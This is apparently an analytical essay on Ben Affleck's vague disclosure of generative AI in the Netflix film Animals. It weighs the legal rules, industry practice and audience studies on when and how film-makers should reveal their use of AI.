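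If the film contains a deep fake in this sense, viewers in France or Germany should have had a notice. Affleck's remarks on a stage in Los Angeles wouldn't have been enough, because the Act requires clear information by the time a viewer first sees or hears the material. A line in the opening credits would be safer than one at the end. It isn't clear whether the European release has such a notice, or needs one. If one is missing, the company that used the AI, or possibly Netflix, would probably be responsible, not Affleck personally.

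### Is there anything similar in the United States?

New York's AI disclosure law for advertisements doesn't cover films. It took effect in June 2026 and requires advertisers to say when an advertisement contains a synthetic performer, meaning an AI-made person who isn't recognisable as anyone real. It exempts advertisements for a film if they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the film does.

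The poster for *Animals*, which Alexander suspected was AI, wouldn't break this law either. It is meant to show Kerry Washington, who is a real performer rather than an invented one, even if her image was altered in an unflattering way.

California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, is aimed at companies that offer widely used AI generators. It exempts services that provide only films, television and similar entertainment not made by their users. Three U.S. House members introduced the Protecting Consumers From Deceptive AI Act in April 2026, with the WGA's support. It would help to develop technical standards for identifying and labelling AI-generated content. The bill has not become law, and a technical standard wouldn't by itself require a director to explain how a shot was made.

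### What do other film-makers tell the public?

With so few rules, film-makers mostly decide for themselves what to say about their use of AI. The examples below vary in who spoke, when, and how much they disclosed.

| Title | Who spoke, and when | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| *The Eternaut* | Netflix, 11 weeks after release | The collapse of a building in Buenos Aires |
| *The American Experiment* | Netflix, July 2026 | 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage |
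| *The Hunt for Gollum* | Andy Serkis, before release | Some of the de-aging |
| Danny Boyle's Netflix film | Boyle, before release | "About 30 seconds" of AI |
| *Animals* | Affleck, nine days before release | "Lots of things", mostly in post-production |
| Most of Netflix's 300 or so titles | Netflix, July 2026 | A total, with no names |

The disclosure about *The Eternaut* (*El Eternauta*) was the most precise, because it identified a scene that anyone can find. Ted Sarandos told investors in July 2025 that the production had used generative AI for a building collapse and had finished the sequence ten times faster than it could have with conventional effects. But the series had come out at the end of April, so its first viewers watched the scene without knowing this. Viewers of *Animals* could know in advance that the film used AI, but not where.

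Serkis's disclosure is specific because he named a task, though "some of the de-aging" leaves out a lot of detail. Boyle's remark, as GamesRadar+ quoted it in a headline, is harder to classify. It is still general, because it doesn't identify a shot or a task, but it does set a limit of 30 seconds, which would be about half of one per cent of a film as long as *Animals*. A viewer can tell from that figure that nearly all of the film is free of AI, but can't tell that from "lots of things".

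Netflix's most important disclosure was in its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), published on 16 July. The letter names only three of the roughly 300 titles: *Glory* from India, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* from Brazil and *The American Experiment* from the United States. It lists enhanced crowds, historical battles and "worldbuilding establishing shots" as examples of the work.

Evangelista and Tallerico suspected that *Animals* used AI for establishing shots. The letter doesn't mention Affleck's film, so it can't confirm their suspicion, but it does show that Netflix productions were using generative AI for this purpose in the same year. According to the letter, some productions would have had to leave out important shots without the technology. Affleck gave a similar reason when he spoke of doing things that would otherwise have been out of reach.

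Netflix was more exact about the documentary series *The American Experiment*. TVBEurope's *Netflix reveals GenAI used on 300 titles this year* reported Sarandos's figure of 17 minutes made with AI, and Fortune's *Netflix made 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast* (2026) added that the work took half the time and cost half as much. These details help investors judge whether AI saves money, but they are a weaker guide to what viewers of a thriller can expect, since people may take the pictures in a documentary as a record of what happened.

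Netflix's letter identifies only three of the 300 titles, or one per cent, so subscribers can't learn from it which the other 297 are. Some film-makers on those titles may have spoken about AI themselves. The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec* drew attention to this on 11 October, two days after *Animals* came out. The headline was unfriendly but fair, because regular Netflix viewers have probably seen some of this work without knowing it.

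### Did Affleck depart from custom?

Whether custom required Affleck to say more depends on whom we compare him with. Among film-makers who have talked about their use of AI, he was one of the least precise. Boyle said how much he used and Serkis said what he used it for, and neither had to reveal a particular shot. Affleck could have given either detail at Screentime. If he later named a task to Chitwood, he has now said about as much as Serkis.

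But this group isn't representative, because the table leaves out directors who used AI and never mentioned it. If most of the filmmakers behind the productions in Netflix's total have said nothing, silence is the usual practice, and Affleck told the public more than most of them did. He also did so before the release, when he could have avoided the question.

Precise disclosures also tend to benefit the people who make them. Netflix used the collapsing building to show investors how fast AI could be, and a small figure like Boyle's is reassuring. Affleck would get neither benefit from a long list of relit faces and replaced skies. Older visual effects are a better comparison. Effects companies often publish before-and-after reels once a film is out, even for changes that nobody was supposed to notice. They do this to win work and awards, not because a rule requires it. *Animals* has been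 out for eight weeks, so a reel released now would still fit that custom.

Vagueness of this kind doesn't break any of these rules. AI work that Netflix never approved would break them, as would copying a performance without the actor's required consent or omitting a required notice in Europe. There is no evidence of any of these in *Animals*. Giving the Screentime audience a full list of his AI shots would not have ensured that Affleck followed the rules.

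## Is protecting the illusion a good reason to withhold the details?

Protecting the illusion is a good reason for Affleck to withhold details about individual shots until people have seen *Animals*. It is a weak reason to withhold them permanently, and it doesn't apply to facts that don't identify particular shots, such as what the software was trained on. His general disclosure probably weakened the illusion somewhat, because viewers know to look for AI but don't know which shots used it.

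### The magician argument, step by step

Affleck made his argument in a few sentences on stage, so he left some of the steps unsaid. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. A film such as *Animals* depends on an illusion of reality.
2. Viewers who know how the film-maker created part of that illusion will find it less convincing.
3. A film-maker shouldn't make a film less convincing for people who are about to watch it.
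4. So Affleck shouldn't point out what he used AI for.

He separately told The Hollywood Reporter that if viewers can see the AI, the effect has failed. In that case the illusion is already gone, and secrecy can't protect it. Protecting the illusion is therefore a reason for secrecy only when nobody can detect the AI, and then viewers can't learn about it unless someone tells them.

The second step is the doubtful one. A thriller needs viewers' attention, and they can worry about the ransom while knowing that the film is made up. Everyone watching *Animals* knows that Kerry Washington is an actor and that nobody kidnapped a child, so an "illusion of reality" can't mean that viewers believe what they see. Knowing about an effect spoils a scene only if viewers think of it at the wrong moment, so a lot depends on when they find out and how much detail they learn.

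### What the comparison gets right

People who go to a magic show agree to be fooled, and would feel cheated if the magician explained everything first. Film audiences have made a similar agreement about effects. They don't expect a caption when an artist has painted a lamp out of a window, and many of them don't mind if software does the painting. In YouGov's *AI and Filmmaking* (2025), a survey of 1,106 American adults, 61% found it acceptable to generate visual effects with AI and 21% did not. Acceptance was highest among people over 65, at 74%, compared with 49% among those under 30.

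Thinking about AI may also change how people watch. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people watching five-second clips, half of them real and half made with Google's Veo 3.1. Participants first watched normally and described what had happened, then did a second task in which they had to say whether each clip was AI-generated. In the generated clips, their eyes rested on each point for less time and jumped further across the picture during the second task than during normal viewing.

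One of the AI clips showed a burning stick popping a balloon. People watching normally looked at the burst, while those looking for AI spread their attention more widely and looked more at the apparatus, where one stick had turned into two. A director would hate for an audience to be looking for AI during a ransom call.

However, Shi and colleagues told their participants to look for AI, which encourages scrutiny much more than a news story about Affleck would. The clips also had no people or plot to distract participants from the search. The experiment supports Affleck's worry that viewers can stop following the story, but it doesn't show how many would.

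### Where the comparison fails

In Fore's version of the quotation, Affleck's magician explains the trick just before the show. The same explanation given after the show can't ruin a trick the audience has already enjoyed. Effects companies rely on this when they publish before-and-after reels of finished films.

A magician has reason to keep his method secret even after a show, because he will perform the trick again tomorrow and the secret is most of what he is selling. Knowing the method does less to spoil a film. People have known for decades that crews remove wires from stunt shots, and they still enjoy stunts. On Netflix, somebody is always about to watch *Animals* for the first time, so even details released afterwards could reach some viewers too early. Plot details carry the same risk, and the usual solution is a spoiler warning.

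The magician also tells everyone in the room, whether or not they want to know. Netflix could instead list the AI shots on a page that only curious people open, and most subscribers would never see it.

The argument also doesn't apply to the people who made the film. The actor who plays Tom was on set for the kitchen scene, so if software later gives him a close-up he never performed, telling him can't spoil the illusion.

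Training data is further still from the trick. Someone who asks whether the magician stole the rabbit isn't asking where he hid it.

A harder problem with viewers' agreement to be tricked is that they accept some uses of AI and reject others. YouGov's respondents were almost evenly split on de-aging an actor, with 38% for and 40% against. Only 18% accepted an AI character in a role that a human would normally play, while 65% rejected it. And 53% said an AI-generated character in a live-action film would make them less interested in watching it. There is no evidence that *Animals* contains one, but "lots of things" doesn't rule it out. Viewers can't be said to have agreed to a trick when they don't know whether it is the kind they accept.

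### Did the general disclosure already cost some of the illusion?

Affleck had said that the film used AI but declined to say where, and Evangelista kept wondering which shots used it.

Knowing only that a film used AI can be more distracting than knowing which shots were altered. Suppose AI altered 25 shots in a 105-minute film, and each shot lasts five seconds on average. A viewer who had memorised a full list of those shots could be distracted by them for about two minutes. A viewer who knew only that the film-makers used AI could be suspicious at any point in the 105 minutes.

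That viewer would also be wrong about most of the shots they took for AI. Participants in the eye-tracking experiment were right about 66% of the time and mistook roughly a third of the real clips for AI. With the same accuracy, someone who judged every shot in the invented film would identify about 16 of the 25 AI shots and mistake about 400 real ones for AI. Few people watch this way, and viewers would suspect fewer shots if they knew that AI was rare.

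Affleck's answer contributed to the suspicion, but the InterPositive sale would have made some critics suspicious even if he had refused to discuss the film's use of AI. For them, an exact answer might have protected more of the illusion than a vague one.

### Do people like a work less when they know about the AI?

The evidence is mixed, and very little of it involves films. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) summarises many studies in which people rate the same painting lower for beauty and worth when researchers label it as AI-made. Studies of music and of abstract paintings at an art fair found similar effects.

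In one result from that summary, people rated an image without knowing who had made it, then rated it lower after learning that it was AI-generated. They had already looked at the image, so the news can't have spoiled that experience. This suggests that part of the harm from disclosure has nothing to do with illusion, and that waiting until after the film to disclose the use of AI wouldn't remove it.

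Other experiments found little or no penalty. In *The reel deal?*, Crosby and McKenzie (2025) gave 500 Americans film pitches written by AI, each with a proposed director and cast. Half knew that AI had written the pitches. According to the researchers' account in ScreenHub's *Generative AI use won’t stop films from winning an Oscar*, the two groups gave similar ratings of how much they expected to enjoy the films and how likely they were to watch them. But a pitch has no illusion to break, and people may not mind an AI-generated idea if they assume that humans will shoot the film.

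In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, write two stories of about 200 words. Each reader read one. Some were told that a human had written it, some that an AI had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Among the 254 readers who passed basic checks, the average rating on a seven-point scale was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. Gaps that small could easily be chance, and the experiment had too few readers to detect a modest penalty for the AI label.

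Readers guessed that the story had taken 148 minutes to write when it was labeled as human-written and six minutes when it was labeled as AI-written. Those who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more, whichever label they saw, though this doesn't prove that they enjoyed it more because they thought more work had gone into it.

For Affleck, this is an argument for giving details. If "we used AI" makes people picture six minutes of typing, a film-maker whose artists spent weeks fixing and checking the software's output has a reason to say so. An artist interviewed for *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) described the backlash after another artist used AI to adjust the colours of a finished animation. Critics treated the AI as more important than everything that artist had done by hand.

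Advertisers have had a more encouraging result. TV Technology's *Study* reports that none of four kinds of AI label lowered any measure of video adverts' performance among 900 American respondents. But an AI video company helped run the research, and people expect less of an advert than of a drama.

The Reality Bending Lab, a research group, has designed a study that comes closer to cinema. It would show people silent film clips, all shot by humans, and label some of them as AI-generated. But it would still compare clips presented as entirely AI-generated with clips presented as entirely human-made. To test Affleck's argument properly, researchers would need to show a whole thriller to several groups and measure how absorbed each group was. One group would be told nothing, another that the film contains AI, and a third which shots used it.

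### Is it worse to admit it or to get caught?

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, participants put less trust in people who disclosed that they had used AI. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had been used for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. The designers are the closest comparison with a film-maker, although a client paying for someone's labour has more reason to object than a Netflix subscriber does.

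Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell most when people used AI quietly and someone else exposed them. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), they concluded that being upfront may still be the better policy.

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with 1,500 American adults. Everyone saw four real health posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Some participants saw posts with a notice saying that AI had edited or generated them. Another group saw no notice, but learned at the end that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such posts and had chosen not to disclose it.

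An early notice lowered trust in the CDC by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The late revelation lowered it by a further 0.50, for a total loss of 0.68. If the same numbers applied to a film-maker who cared only about trust, silence would be the better choice only if the chance of exposure was below about 26% (0.18/0.68). In a film with a large crew and outside effects companies, the chance of someone talking may well be higher.

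That sum is only a rough guide, because people want accuracy from a health agency and entertainment from a thriller. Affleck's position also differs because he has admitted to using AI, so nobody can expose him for that. Somebody could still reveal a particular use that viewers would mind, such as a digital replica. But news that software had replaced a grey sky would hardly shock anyone who had read his Screentime remarks.

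Both sets of experiments tested whether gentler wording helps, and it didn't. Schilke and Reimann's participants still lost trust when they heard that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had checked its output. In the CDC experiment, "edited by AI" did no better than "generated by AI". But Long and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with news headlines in which the penalty disappeared once readers had an explanation of how little the AI had done. Most had assumed the AI did everything, and a proper explanation might correct that assumption when a softer word probably wouldn't.

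The reason for using AI also seems to matter. LeeYouk cites a study in which people reacted better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it used them to save money. Affleck has already given two reasons, speed and the ability to do things that would otherwise be out of reach. Viewers will probably respond better to the second, but they can't judge it without an example.

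### What do viewers say they want?

Most viewers say they want to know when films and television use AI. Hub Entertainment Research's *AI & Audiences* (2025) surveyed 2,500 Americans aged 16 to 74 in November 2025. According to Luminate's *Consumers Prefer to Know When Gen AI Is Used* (2026), 72% said companies should always disclose such use, 21% wanted disclosure only for major uses and 7% thought it unnecessary. Asked what worried them about AI, 59% chose not knowing what is real and 57% chose the loss of jobs.

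These figures are less awkward for Affleck than they look. The question was whether companies should disclose their use of AI, not how much detail they should give. Affleck did disclose his, so someone in the 72% could be satisfied with his answer at Screentime.

In a National Research Group survey of American video game players, reported by Luminate, 49% wanted full disclosure of where developers had used AI, 31% wanted a general statement that they had used it, 17% wanted to hear only about major AI features and 3% wanted no disclosure. So about half of these players would find an answer like Affleck's too vague. Film viewers may differ, since players have had their own arguments about AI art and dialogue.

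*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) showed 40 people news stories with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. About two-thirds said they preferred the detailed version, yet it was the only one that lowered their trust. Most of those who preferred one line wanted more detail to be available on request. The study is too small to settle much, but its "detail on demand" would suit a film well. A short notice would inform everyone, and those who wanted the list could look it up.

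### A different reason to keep quiet

The experiments suggest that any film-maker might also withhold the details to avoid being judged more harshly for using AI. One person LeeYouk interviewed made magazine images for Instagram and used AI to extend pictures to fit the layout. This person considered the changes minor and hadn't disclosed them, partly for fear that viewers would see an AI label, assume the whole post was AI and scroll past.

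Film-makers have seen that audiences can turn against a film for using AI. The Duke Sanford School of Public Policy describes the online backlash against *The Brutalist* and against *Emilia Pérez*, whose makers used AI to extend the vocal range of one of its lead actresses. *Emilia Pérez* still won two of the 13 Oscars it was nominated for, and nobody can tell how much the AI hurt its chances, if at all.

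None of this shows why Affleck held back. He gave his own reason, and some of his actions don't fit well with a fear of penalties. He answered the question at Screentime when he could have dodged it, and he called the film a good example, which would be odd if he hoped people wouldn't notice.

A film-maker who only wanted to protect the illusion wouldn't mind naming the software, or publishing the details once most of the audience had seen the film. One who feared a penalty would want to keep both quiet indefinitely, because viewers can think less of a film after they've seen it. Continued silence would still be only weak evidence of that fear, because Netflix may control what Affleck can publish, or he may not have got round to it.

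Studios could also benefit from openness. TheWrap quotes a study by National Research Group, a market research company, which predicts that studios that explain how and why they use AI "will have an advantage". But the experiments on trust give studios good reason to doubt this forecast.

### Four options for Animals

No experiment has compared different kinds of AI disclosure for a feature film, so the effects in this table are partly inferred from the studies of stories, images and health posts.

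| Option | While people watch | What they can learn | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Most have no reason to think about AI | Nothing | The biggest loss of trust if somebody else reveals it |
| A general credit | They may suspect any shot | That the film contains AI | Suspicion falls on real photography, and a use that viewers dislike could still come out |
| Details after release | Those who avoid the details watch as they would have anyway | Which shots or tasks involved AI | Some people think less of a film they enjoyed |
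| A full list beforehand | Those who read it may watch for the listed shots | Everything, before they decide whether to watch | Distraction, and a penalty before anyone has seen the film |

Silence protects the illusion best, as long as nobody reveals the AI use. In the CDC experiment, people who saw no notice didn't suspect AI. But without disclosure, viewers can't avoid uses they object to, and withholding the details may conflict with the EU's rules. Affleck has also already discussed the AI use at Screentime.

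A general credit is honest but incomplete, and its effect on the illusion depends on where it appears. In the short fiction experiment, 14% of readers couldn't correctly recall the author line they had seen just before the story, so many viewers would probably forget a line in the opening titles. A line in the end credits can't distract anyone during the film. A famous director's remark in the news a week before the release is likely to harm the illusion more than a credit in either place.

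Only a full list beforehand lets people make a fully informed choice about whether to watch, which would matter a lot for a film with digital replicas. Affleck's argument is strongest for a film with only a few repaired reflections, because viewers would have to study a long list of things they don't mind.

Publishing the details after release would preserve nearly all of the illusion Affleck wanted to protect. This would work best with a more informative notice beforehand, for example that the film contains about two minutes of AI-assisted images and no digital replicas, if that were true. Viewers would then know how much AI the film contained and that it didn't include digital replicas, the use many of them like least, without knowing where to look.

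It is too late for a better notice on *Animals*, but the details could still come out. Viewership had fallen sharply by the end of October, so most of the people whose illusion Affleck was protecting have probably seen the film.
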